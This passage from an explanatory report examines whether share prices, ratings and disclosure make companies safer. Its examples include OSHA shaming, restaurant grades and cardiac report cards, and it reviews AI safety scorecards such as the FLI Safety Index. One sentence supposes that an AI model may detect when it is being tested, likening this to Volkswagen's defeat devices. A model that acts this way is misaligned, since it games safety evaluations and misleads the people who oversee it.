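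Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues estimated that the scandal also cost other German car brands, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, billions of dollars in American sales, even though some customers who left Volkswagen presumably went to them. Some of the loss came from a move away from diesel cars in general, but the researchers attributed most of it to a reputation that the German companies shared. This is evidence for the theory of collective reputation. Buyers weren't necessarily being unfair, since the maker of Mercedes-Benz later paid about $1.5 billion to settle similar accusations in the United States.

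### Event studies of AI incidents

The best-known share-price fall after an AI failure is Alphabet's in February 2023, when Google's chatbot Bard made a factual error in a promotional video. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of public failures by applications built on language models, says the error contributed to a $100 billion fall in the company's value. That figure is the whole fall, not adjusted for movements in the wider market. Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, so investors may have worried mainly that Google was behind. The error was about a space telescope and hurt nobody. The episode shows that investors care how good an AI product is, but it is little evidence of whether they care about its safety.

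In almost 90% of the incidents in *RealHarm*, the main harm to the organisation running the AI system was damage to its reputation. It was financial loss in only two. About a fifth of the reputational cases had severe consequences, and the organisation often took the system offline. But the collection includes only failures that became public, so it was bound to contain a lot of bad publicity, and it can't show how often companies keep failures quiet.

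*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies, and it found that the failures reduced the companies' value. The people affected by such failures are often the company's customers, so the finding agrees with the older research on harm to trading partners. But many companies that offer AI services did not develop the underlying model, and the study doesn't show whether investors also lowered their valuation of the developer.

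*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger average abnormal return, −21.04% across five American companies. It estimates that the wider financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. If one of the five companies had lost 85% of its value for any reason and the other four had lost 5% each, the average would also be −21%. The 21% figure is therefore not a reliable guide to what another company would lose after an AI incident.

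AI companies are also unusually hard to assess with event studies. Johannesson and colleagues warn in their title that news about one AI company can spill over to others and skew the result. Suppose that after a scandal, shares in the company at fault fall by 10% and its competitors' shares fall by 6% because people lose trust in all of them. A researcher who uses those competitors as the benchmark will treat a 6% fall as normal and report a loss of only 4%. If customers instead move to the competitors and their shares rise by 3%, the same method gives a loss of 13%. Event studies of AI therefore tend to understate the damage from a scandal that hurts the whole industry and overstate it when competitors benefit.

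*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorts 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk into four categories (misinformation, privacy, misuse, and social and environmental harm) and examines whether shares that are more exposed to each kind of news earn different returns. Investors appear to price at least one of these risks, but not all of them. The misinformation category is closely tied to news about regulation, so a price on it may reflect uncertainty about policy more than harm from false information. None of the categories is specifically about AI systems that escape their developers' control.

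*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matches AI incidents with the risks the companies involved had disclosed to investors. The disclosures covered half of the matched incidents and mostly left out harms to society at large. The companies may have omitted those harms because they cost them nothing, or they may have left out a real financial risk. The paper proposes linking the incidents to fines, lawsuits and share prices to find out which. As of November 2026, therefore, nobody had used this collection of incidents to test whether investors punish AI companies for harming strangers.

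### How far the result about strangers applies to AI

If AI companies are like polluters, a company whose model helps criminals write malware should expect to lose about as much as courts and regulators make it pay, because its other customers have no selfish reason to leave.

Reputational penalties might still be larger for AI companies than for polluters. A chatbot user can switch to a competitor in minutes, while a factory can't easily change its electricity supplier, so even mild disapproval could drive an AI company's customers away. AI companies also depend on a small number of researchers, who may care more about strangers than the average investor does. Customers can also learn about their own risk from a harmful incident. For example, a bank might reasonably worry that a developer who failed to stop criminals from misusing its model has also been careless with the bank's data. These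 arguments are plausible, but none of the studies above tested them, and people could have made similar arguments about polluters, whose reputational penalty turned out to be negligible.

Event studies may not soon show how share prices respond when AI companies are caught causing harm. Armour and colleagues used 260 trading days of prices to work out each company's normal return. Anthropic's shares will need about a year of trading to provide that much data. Unlisted companies have no daily share price to study. Alphabet and Microsoft have long price histories, but they earn so much from other products that an AI scandal might barely affect their share prices.

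A share price is an even worse guide to the risk of catastrophe, and a steady share price is no evidence that an AI company is safe. Shareholders can't lose more than the value of their shares, so if a company worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, its owners bear at most a tenth of it. Investors may also ignore a possible disaster because it has never happened, or because it would ruin them whichever shares they owned.

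When investors do react, shareholders bear the loss. Managers have a reason to change their conduct only if they own shares or expect to lose pay or their jobs. When a company harms strangers, most of the shareholders' loss has to come from the law. A VoxEU column on the British findings concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for wrongs against third parties than for wrongs against customers, because the market adds its own penalty only when customers are wronged.

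## Public ratings, disclosure and self-regulation in other industries

Ratings and disclosure in other industries provide more direct evidence than share prices about whether publicity makes companies safer. Researchers have checked whether companies' behaviour improved after governments, ratings firms or trade associations publicised it. A company can often raise its score without improving anything else, so the most useful studies also look at outcomes the company can't easily manipulate, such as injuries or deaths.

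### Naming unsafe workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of American workplaces each year. In 2009 OSHA's head office told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases named the company, described what inspectors had found, and went to local newspapers and trade publications. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) examined whether the releases made other workplaces safer.

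Workplaces with very large fines differ from the rest, so Johnson compared what happened near workplaces fined just above the cut-off with what happened near those fined just below it. A company fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000. OSHA also kept the cut-off secret, so companies couldn't argue their fines down to just below it. For each fined workplace, Johnson counted the violations that inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres.

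In Johnson's 2017 draft, a fine above the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points, because OSHA's offices didn't follow the rule strictly. Later inspections found an average of 0.45 fewer violations at neighbours of workplaces just above the cut-off than at neighbours of those just below it, which averaged 2.36. If the press releases caused that whole difference, each one prevented 0.45 ÷ 0.26, or about 1.7 violations per inspection, a fall of 73%. The effect weakened with distance but was still detectable up to 50 kilometres away. Violations at nearby workplaces in other industries didn't change, which makes a local trend an unlikely explanation.

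The improvement seems to have involved more than paperwork. Neighbouring workplaces reduced the kinds of violation that the press release hadn't mentioned at least as much as those it had. Over the following three years, the areas around workplaces fined above the cut-off had 47% fewer inspections prompted by a death or by several workers going to hospital. Such accidents are rare, so this estimate is imprecise.

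Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The 2017 draft estimated 40 or more, but that counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres, and Johnson called it a likely underestimate. The 210 figure probably covers a wider area, since Johnson's 2022 slides give a figure of more than 200 inspections alongside effects out to 50 kilometres. The 73% figure is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on how many workplaces are counted.

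Press releases improved safety only where trade unions were strong. Johnson attributes this to workers, who can use news about a dangerous employer to demand better conditions from their own if they have some bargaining power. Customers may have mattered too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised its violations. But if customers had been the main source of pressure, safety would probably have improved somewhat where unions were weak as well.

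### Rating polluters

OSHA publicised only the worst offenders, whereas ratings firms publish good and bad marks. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) examines environmental ratings from KLD, a research firm that advised socially minded investors. KLD had expanded its coverage to many more companies, so Chatterji and Toffel could compare newly rated companies with companies it still did not rate. An earlier version, *Shamed and Able* (2007), covers more than 650 American companies. Companies with poor ratings improved the most, especially if they had cheap ways to do so.

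The comparison with unrated companies matters because companies with unusually bad records tend to improve even without being rated. Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley made a similar comparison, using companies that KLD added between 2001 and 2004. According to Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters*, companies with poor ratings tended to cut their toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none. The number of rated competitors also affected how companies behaved, including those KLD had never rated.

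Both studies have the same weakness, because American factories estimate and report their own toxic emissions. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared these reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the large reductions that factories reported. Some of the response to KLD's ratings may therefore have been a change in the estimates rather than in emissions. Johnson's evidence is stronger on this point because OSHA's inspectors counted the violations.

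### Restaurant grades and a disputed fall in food poisoning

For many years, the standard example of successful disclosure was Los Angeles County's letter grades for restaurant hygiene. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. Two months later, the county began giving every restaurant it inspected a card showing its grade. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card immediately, while others at first let owners decide.

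Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), reported three effects:

- Where display was compulsory, hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points out of 100, or 5.3%.
- Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue hadn't responded to changes in its hygiene at all.
- Hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%, compared with the rest of California and with admissions for other digestive illnesses.

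Only the third result showed that restaurants had become cleaner. Scores could also have risen because inspectors became more lenient once a bad grade could cost an owner money. When the county changed its marking scheme in July 1997, the average score rose by 8 points, and Jin and Leslie assumed that the change had not made any kitchen cleaner.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reproduced the fall in hospital admissions and then showed that the grades probably hadn't caused it. Jin and Leslie's data on admissions began in 1995. Ho and colleagues extended the data back to 1983 and found that Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which peaked around 1994. The main source appears to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Egg producers introduced stricter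 safety measures, and cases were already falling across the region when Los Angeles began grading restaurants.

Neighbouring Orange County did not grade its restaurants, yet its rate of reported salmonella fell by 41% in 1998, against 20% in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues also applied the original method to the rest of Southern California as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, though none had changed its grading policy. The method estimated a fall of about 24%, close to the 27% it estimated for Los Angeles with the same data. When Ho and colleagues compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California and corrected a flaw in the original statistical model, the effect of grading disappeared.

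Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles did fall compared with central and northern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. This is possible, since restaurant chains operate across county lines. But the outbreak is the better explanation, because a spillover can't explain why the decline began years before the first grade card, and Ho and colleagues found no statistical sign of one.

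Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue. Diners therefore probably rewarded an A, which gave restaurants good reason to want one, but there is no longer much evidence that fewer people got food poisoning as a result. Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grading after the original paper, and officials or commentators cited its finding about illness in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues examined. Ho had earlier reported "uniform grade inflation" in San Diego in *Fudging the nudge*. Ho also found that New York's inspectors disagreed so much that the grades there were unreliable.

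The way an agency presents a score also matters. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to put hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Purchase intentions fell by 12% for restaurants with low scores compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages produced a further 9% drop, and restaurants that received one warning became less likely to get another. The second warning would have depended on a hygiene inspection, so this result also can't show whether kitchens became cleaner or inspectors became more lenient.

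### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

Phillip Leslie, one of the two economists behind the Los Angeles study, told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that health insurers graded on a report card might try to improve their grades even if the criteria were not ideal. Hospitals had already provided an example of this after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s.

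Suppose a hospital operates on 80 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die, and 20 frail ones, of whom 10% die. Its death rate is 3.6%. If it turns the frail patients away, the rate falls to 2%, although no surgeon has improved. If 15% of the frail patients die without the operation, deaths among the same 100 people rise from 3.6 to 4.6.

The states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, which should remove the incentive to turn frail patients away. But surgeons can see signs of frailty that the adjustment misses, and hospitals supply the data it uses. Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's adjusted death rate had fallen by 41% in three years, while the unadjusted rate had fallen by only 21%. The two differed because hospitals were recording their patients as much sicker than before. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld pointed out that the recorded share of patients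 with chronic lung disease had risen from about 7% to 17%, which better record-keeping or exaggeration can explain more easily than a real increase in the disease.

David Dranove and colleagues (2003) avoided this problem. They studied elderly patients across the United States between 1987 and 1994, comparing changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in states that had no report cards. They measured how ill patients were by hospital spending on them in the year before admission, which surgeons could not alter. By this measure, the patients receiving bypass surgery in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere, so surgeons were apparently avoiding the sickest patients.

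Dranove and colleagues also followed everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon operated. Hospitals can't choose who has a heart attack, so this group includes the people whom surgeons turned away. The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but overall, costs rose and health got worse, particularly for sicker patients. The researchers concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

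This result is more troubling than grade inflation, which misleads people but doesn't change the underlying conduct. Here, trying to score well seems to have hurt patients. An AI company could similarly move its best safety staff from an obscure but serious danger to whatever a public scorecard counts.

### Publishing the harmless numbers

Companies can also choose which numbers to report. Christopher Marquis, Michael Toffel and Yanhua Zhou (2016) measured this selectivity in 4,750 companies from 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. They calculated the share of relevant environmental indicators that each company disclosed, then recalculated it with each indicator weighted by the damage it represented. The difference between the two shares measures how selective the company was. For example, a company that discloses half of its indicators appears fairly open, but if those indicators account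 for only 10% of the damage it does, the difference is 40 percentage points.

The companies that did the most environmental damage disclosed less selectively than others, especially in countries where they faced more scrutiny and more exposure to international norms. This suggests that scrutiny limits greenwashing. But a company that publishes nothing gets zero on both shares and so counts as not selective, which means a low score can reflect either candour or silence. Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts that harsher scrutiny will push some companies from half-truths into silence, so scrutiny could lower scores without making companies more candid. The companies also differed in many ways besides how closely people watched them, so the study can't establish that scrutiny was the cause.

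### Greenhushing

Some companies keep quiet about the good work they do, a practice called greenhushing. Xavier Font and colleagues (2017) checked 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District and found that they publicised only about 30% of the sustainable things they did. Many of the owners thought that guests on holiday would rather not hear about it. Fear of criticism can also keep companies quiet, because publicising one good practice invites people to look for bad ones.

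The lost publicity may be harmless if the good work continues, but it doesn't always. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes research by Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos on KLD's first ratings of corporate charity in the early 1990s. KLD rated a company as generous if it gave at least 1.5% of its pretax profits. It hoped the other companies would try to catch up, but they didn't. The companies with the good rating cut their giving by about a quarter, from above 2% of profits to about 1.5%.

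Lewis and Carlos suspect that managers didn't want investors to think they were wasting shareholders' money, or didn't want a reputation for generosity to attract extra scrutiny. Analysts and institutional investors did later penalise companies with favourable ratings. But there may also be a simpler explanation, because average giving fell almost exactly to KLD's threshold. A company that gives 2% gets the same rating as one that gives 1.5%, and some managers may have cut their giving for that reason. Either explanation would be a problem for AI safety, because some investors and customers regard caution as a cost, and a rating with a single pass mark gives a company no credit for exceeding it.

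A company may also choose not to disclose a good rating because it is confident in its reputation. Restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, could choose whether to display their hygiene grades, and only 58% did. *Incomplete Disclosure* reports that among A-grade restaurants, the better ones were less likely to display their grades than the weaker ones. The researchers think that customers already trusted the excellent restaurants, while restaurants closer to the borderline needed the certificate. Outsiders who treat every failure to disclose as a sign of poor performance will therefore misjudge some of the best companies.

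### Responsible Care and the problem of free riders

Companies that share a reputation sometimes try to protect it by agreeing on common standards. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The main American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care a few years later and made participation a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and other matters. But the association did not at first require outside audits, and it did not expel members for breaking the codes.

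Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) used factories' reports of toxic emissions to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies. They adjusted for the size of each factory, the kind of chemicals it made and how toxic its emissions were. The companies that joined tended to pollute more than others in their line of business. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and some of the evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that industry self-regulation is hard to keep effective without explicit penalties, because poor performers could join and benefit from the programme's reputation without changing what they did.

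Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger supports this conclusion for pollution but not for accidents. Companies that join may differ from those that don't in ways that also affect their conduct, so they used statistical methods designed to separate the programme's effect from the decision to join. Using data from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a factory's toxicity-weighted pollution by 16% and, in a companion paper on the same period, that it reduced accidents by 69%.

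Both estimates assume that whatever pushed companies to join had no other effect on their factories, which nobody can fully check. If both are right, a plausible explanation for the difference is that an explosion is visible, can kill a company's own workers and destroy its plant, and reminds people of Bhopal, while routine pollution is less noticeable and mostly harms strangers. AI companies that cooperate on safety might similarly do better at preventing spectacular failures of their own systems than at reducing diffuse harm to the public.

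### What nuclear operators did differently

After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies went much further and founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sent teams of experienced operators to examine every plant. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) describes how INPO worked, based on interviews and documents.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each plant but kept the grades from the public. At a yearly meeting, it told the industry's chief executives how the plants had done, so a manager with a badly run plant had to face the other companies whose future depended on that plant. The grades could also affect what a company paid for insurance. INPO's inspectors knew the work well enough to recognise a poor operator, and the secrecy encouraged plant staff to speak openly about mistakes.

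Even so, peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but they did not change. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board of directors that management was to blame, and the chief executive soon left. Rees argued that INPO's influence depended on the regulator, because a company that ignored its peers risked having the regulator close its plant.

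The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. But Rees had no comparison group. The government tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The case shows in detail how companies with a shared reputation can discipline each other, but it is weaker evidence than Johnson's of how much difference the discipline made.

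### The conditions that AI companies meet

Publicity worked best when someone other than the company collected the facts. OSHA's inspectors and INPO's teams went on site and decided for themselves what to examine, while members of Responsible Care originally vouched for their own compliance. The audit trial in Gujarat showed that outside inspectors also need to be independent of the company they inspect. AI companies sometimes let outsiders test their models, but they usually control the access, and much of the information behind ratings of AI companies is what the companies have chosen to publish.

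The published measure also has to stay close to the harm that people care about. If a company removed every workplace hazard that OSHA checks for, its workers would be safer. Most AI safety tests are less closely linked to harm, and a model may detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did. Researchers also need enough accidents to check whether better scores mean less harm. While planning an experiment on restaurant grades around Seattle, Ho and colleagues realised that hospital admissions for food poisoning fluctuated too much to reveal even a 20% improvement. There are no AI catastrophes to count, but leaked conversations, bad medical advice and successful misuse are common enough that a good reporting system could show whether better-rated companies caused less harm.

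Somebody also has to care about the information and be able to act on it. The workers in Johnson's study were in danger themselves and had unions to bargain for them. According to Choices, a magazine on food and farm economics, reputation worked less well for restaurants in tourist areas because their customers rarely came back. AI companies depend on regular customers, and on researchers whose skills give them more bargaining power than most factory workers have. This condition is therefore best met for risks to users and for risks to other people that staff care about.

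Companies with poor ratings improved most when improvement was cheap. An embarrassed AI company can publish a missing policy, fix a security hole or hire more testers without falling far behind its rivals, but postponing its best model by six months could put it far behind. Publicity is therefore more likely to lead to the cheaper measures, whether or not they reduce the risk most.

There are few leading AI developers, which should make it easier for them to watch each other, as nuclear operators did. But nuclear companies mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they could share what they learned without losing customers. AI developers compete directly and have secrets to protect. An AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations would have to examine unreleased models without passing those secrets to competitors, and it would need backing from a regulator with the power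 to stop a company that ignored the institute's findings.

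## Scorecards of AI companies' safety practices

Nonprofits and universities grade AI companies mostly on what the companies publish. Few outsiders can inspect the companies in person, the way INPO's teams inspected nuclear plants. The grades could reward companies for being careful, or just for working on whatever the graders count.

### How evidence becomes a grade

The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The July 2026 edition rates nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets independent experts test a model before release. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety here means being prepared to control AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

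The institute produces the grades in four steps:

1. Its staff gather evidence from company documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a questionnaire that they send to each company.
2. They arrange the evidence in grading sheets, which set out what each company has done on each indicator.
3. Outside experts (seven in 2026) read the sheets and give each company a letter grade for each domain. They grade only the domains they know about, and they decide for themselves how much each indicator should count.
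4. The institute converts the letters to points, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains.

The domains count equally, so a company that improves by a full letter in information sharing gains a sixth of a point overall, exactly as much as it would gain from the same improvement in existential safety. The results were:

| Company | Overall score, summer 2025 | Overall score, summer 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
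|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI narrowly missed one, although one passage of the report credits it with a C+.

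The experts grade against a fixed standard, so a company can come first and still do badly. They placed the top three above the rest for their research and their support of outside researchers, but thought that even these companies had "no explicit safety strategy" for highly advanced AI. A company that came first with a C+ could still advertise its products as safer than the alternatives, and one expert worried about companies doing this when the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

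### Comparing one year with another

Most of the changes in companies' grades since 2025 are too small to interpret. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) used 33 indicators. The institute has since moved lobbying from the governance domain to information sharing and dropped two of the tests of how well models resist attack. Only four of the six reviewers returned in 2026, and three new ones joined them. If the new reviewers graded half a letter more generously than the other four, they would raise the average by about 0.2, which is roughly how much OpenAI and Google DeepMind gained. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

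The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) is a closer match to the 2026 edition because all 35 of its indicators carried over, although it had eight reviewers. Between the two editions, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept the same grades, OpenAI fell from C+ to C, and Meta rose from D to D+.

xAI's fall from 1.23 to 0.65 in a year is harder to dismiss as noise. Its grade for current harms dropped from D+ to F. The institute had added an indicator for serious incidents, and reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its model Grok had produced sexual images of children. xAI also left the 2026 questionnaire unanswered after answering the one in summer 2025, and its grade for information sharing fell from C+ to D. So at least part of the fall reflects what xAI told the institute, which may have little to do with how dangerous its models were.

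### Weaker pledges and better grades

The 2026 reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached specified danger thresholds. Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The reviewers thought Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its pledge.

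Yet all four companies got better grades for their safety frameworks than they had a year earlier:

| Company | Safety frameworks, summer 2025 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− |

Some of the improvement may come from a change of method. In summer 2025 the institute used an assessment by SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, whereas in 2026 its own reviewers did all the scoring. The companies had also published fuller frameworks, and reviewers praised Anthropic's for its detailed definitions and thresholds. But the four indicators in this domain cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. None is specifically about whether it has kept its pledge to pause, which is probably the promise in its framework that would set it back most in a race. A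 company can therefore raise its score by describing its procedures more thoroughly, even if it withdraws that pledge.

### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

Other scorecards check companies against their own promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined eight commitments that the White House first obtained from AI companies in 2023. They included searching models for dangerous behaviour, reporting models' limitations, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy).

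The researchers divided the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI scored highest of the 16 companies, with 25 out of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. The average was 53%. Apple scored lowest, with 13%, though it had signed only in July 2024 and had much less time than the others. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero.

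A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because the researchers counted only what it had published, and some secrecy about how a company guards its model weights is sensible. Companies could also score points without much effort. Those that made no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking them, and every company got a point for having a forum for sharing information, because they had all joined the same US government consortium.

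Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments for much of this uncertainty. The White House set up no way to monitor whether companies kept their promises, and only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. The study also can't show that the promises changed what companies did. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%, but the researchers suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments.

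The promises companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The thresholds were due before the next summit, in early 2025.

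METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tracks which companies have published safety frameworks. According to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies signed in Seoul, four joined later, and twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not, including Mistral and Zhipu AI. The 2026 Index found that these two still had no published framework more than a year after the deadline.

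METR warns that listing a framework is not an endorsement. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, went further and rated each signatory's policy. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* says that many of the published policies did address serious risks such as biological weapons and deceptive models. However, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, says that people noticed which companies had safety plans but paid almost no attention to what the plans contained or whether anyone followed them. If that is right, a company's reputation gains nearly as much from a weak framework as from a strong one.

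### Grading openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about matters such as training data, energy use and tests for risk. The index does not measure safety, since a company could score well by being open about dangerous practices. But openness makes dangerous practices more likely to be exposed.

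The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. These averages aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and the set of companies changed each year. But some of the decline is real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it didn't. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14.

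IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If they are right, a ranking pushes the leading developers towards the average but gives them little reason to exceed it. But these companies are alike in other ways, and they may have ranked close together because they have similar secrets to protect.

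The scorecards can disagree about the same company because they measure different things, so a company can usually find one that rates it well. OpenAI came first in the White House study and second in the Safety Index. But in the 2025 Transparency Index, it ranked fifth among the six companies that appeared in all three editions. IBM scored 95 for transparency but 53% on the White House commitments.

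### What companies changed in response

The best evidence that a scorecard changed what companies did comes from the second edition of the Transparency Index. In 2024 its researchers asked companies to submit reports on their practices, and the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Every company that had also taken part in 2023 published something new. Companies also developed internal procedures for answering the researchers' questions. A scorecard can therefore get information out of companies, but some of this information was easy to give. Several companies, for instance, only clarified that they hadn't used human labour to create training data.

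The evidence for the Safety Index is thinner. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their full whistleblowing policies, which set out how staff can report dangers and how they are protected if they do. A year later only Anthropic had done so. The advice may have helped, but Anthropic had also endorsed a California law that protects whistleblowers at AI companies, so it had other reasons to publish its policy. OpenAI had published its own policy before the institute gave this advice, apparently because of the scandal that followed press reports about clauses restricting criticism of the company.

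Companies did not follow the more demanding advice. In 2025 the institute asked all the companies to publish concrete plans for controlling the highly advanced AI they hoped to build. In 2026 the reviewers still found no credible plan.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said the questionnaire was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and pointed out that more than half the companies had answered it. Three of seven answered in summer 2025, and five of nine in 2026. This is reasonable evidence that companies care about their grades, but nobody has documented a case in which a company delayed a model or spent substantially more on safety because of a grade.

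This fits what happened with ratings in other industries, where companies with poor marks improved most when improvement was cheap. The web page for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists ways for companies to raise their future scores "with relatively modest effort". But the first item for Anthropic is to restore its pledge to pause, and pausing would be a large sacrifice if a threshold were reached and its rivals carried on.

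### Raising a score by filling in a form

One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire. xAI didn't, and its overall score of 0.65 was just below the 0.7 it needed for a D−. If the reviewers gave all ten indicators equal weight, and answering would have raised xAI from 0 to 4 points on this one, its information-sharing score would have risen by 0.4 and its overall score by a sixth of that, or about 0.07. xAI would then have scored 0.72 and moved from an F to a D− without changing its models, safeguards or staff.

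The real effect could be smaller or larger, because reviewers choose their own weights and may notice when an answer is perfunctory. The questionnaire lets companies skip difficult or inconvenient questions. A full answer would be more useful to the public, but it might lower the company's score by revealing a weakness.

OpenAI ran into this problem as the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to its internal use of new models. It admitted that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Reviewers criticised this gap, and the institute told OpenAI to close it. Companies that disclosed nothing could not attract the same criticism, much as silence protects some companies in Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwashing. OpenAI still led the risk assessment domain, so its candour evidently didn't ruin its grade.

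The Safety Index is meant to reward conduct as well as written policies, more so than the other scorecards. Meta, for example, scored reasonably well for the quality of its whistleblowing policy, but reviewers marked it down for enforcing an agreement that stops a former director from criticising the company. By contrast, Wang and colleagues gave Meta a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, while noting that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. For consistency, they credited any step towards a commitment, whatever else the company did.

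Even so, the Safety Index depends largely on what companies choose to reveal. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful and that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Graders of AI companies usually can't make inspections, as Gujarat's auditors could, but they have the advantage that the companies don't choose or pay them.

### The graders' own views

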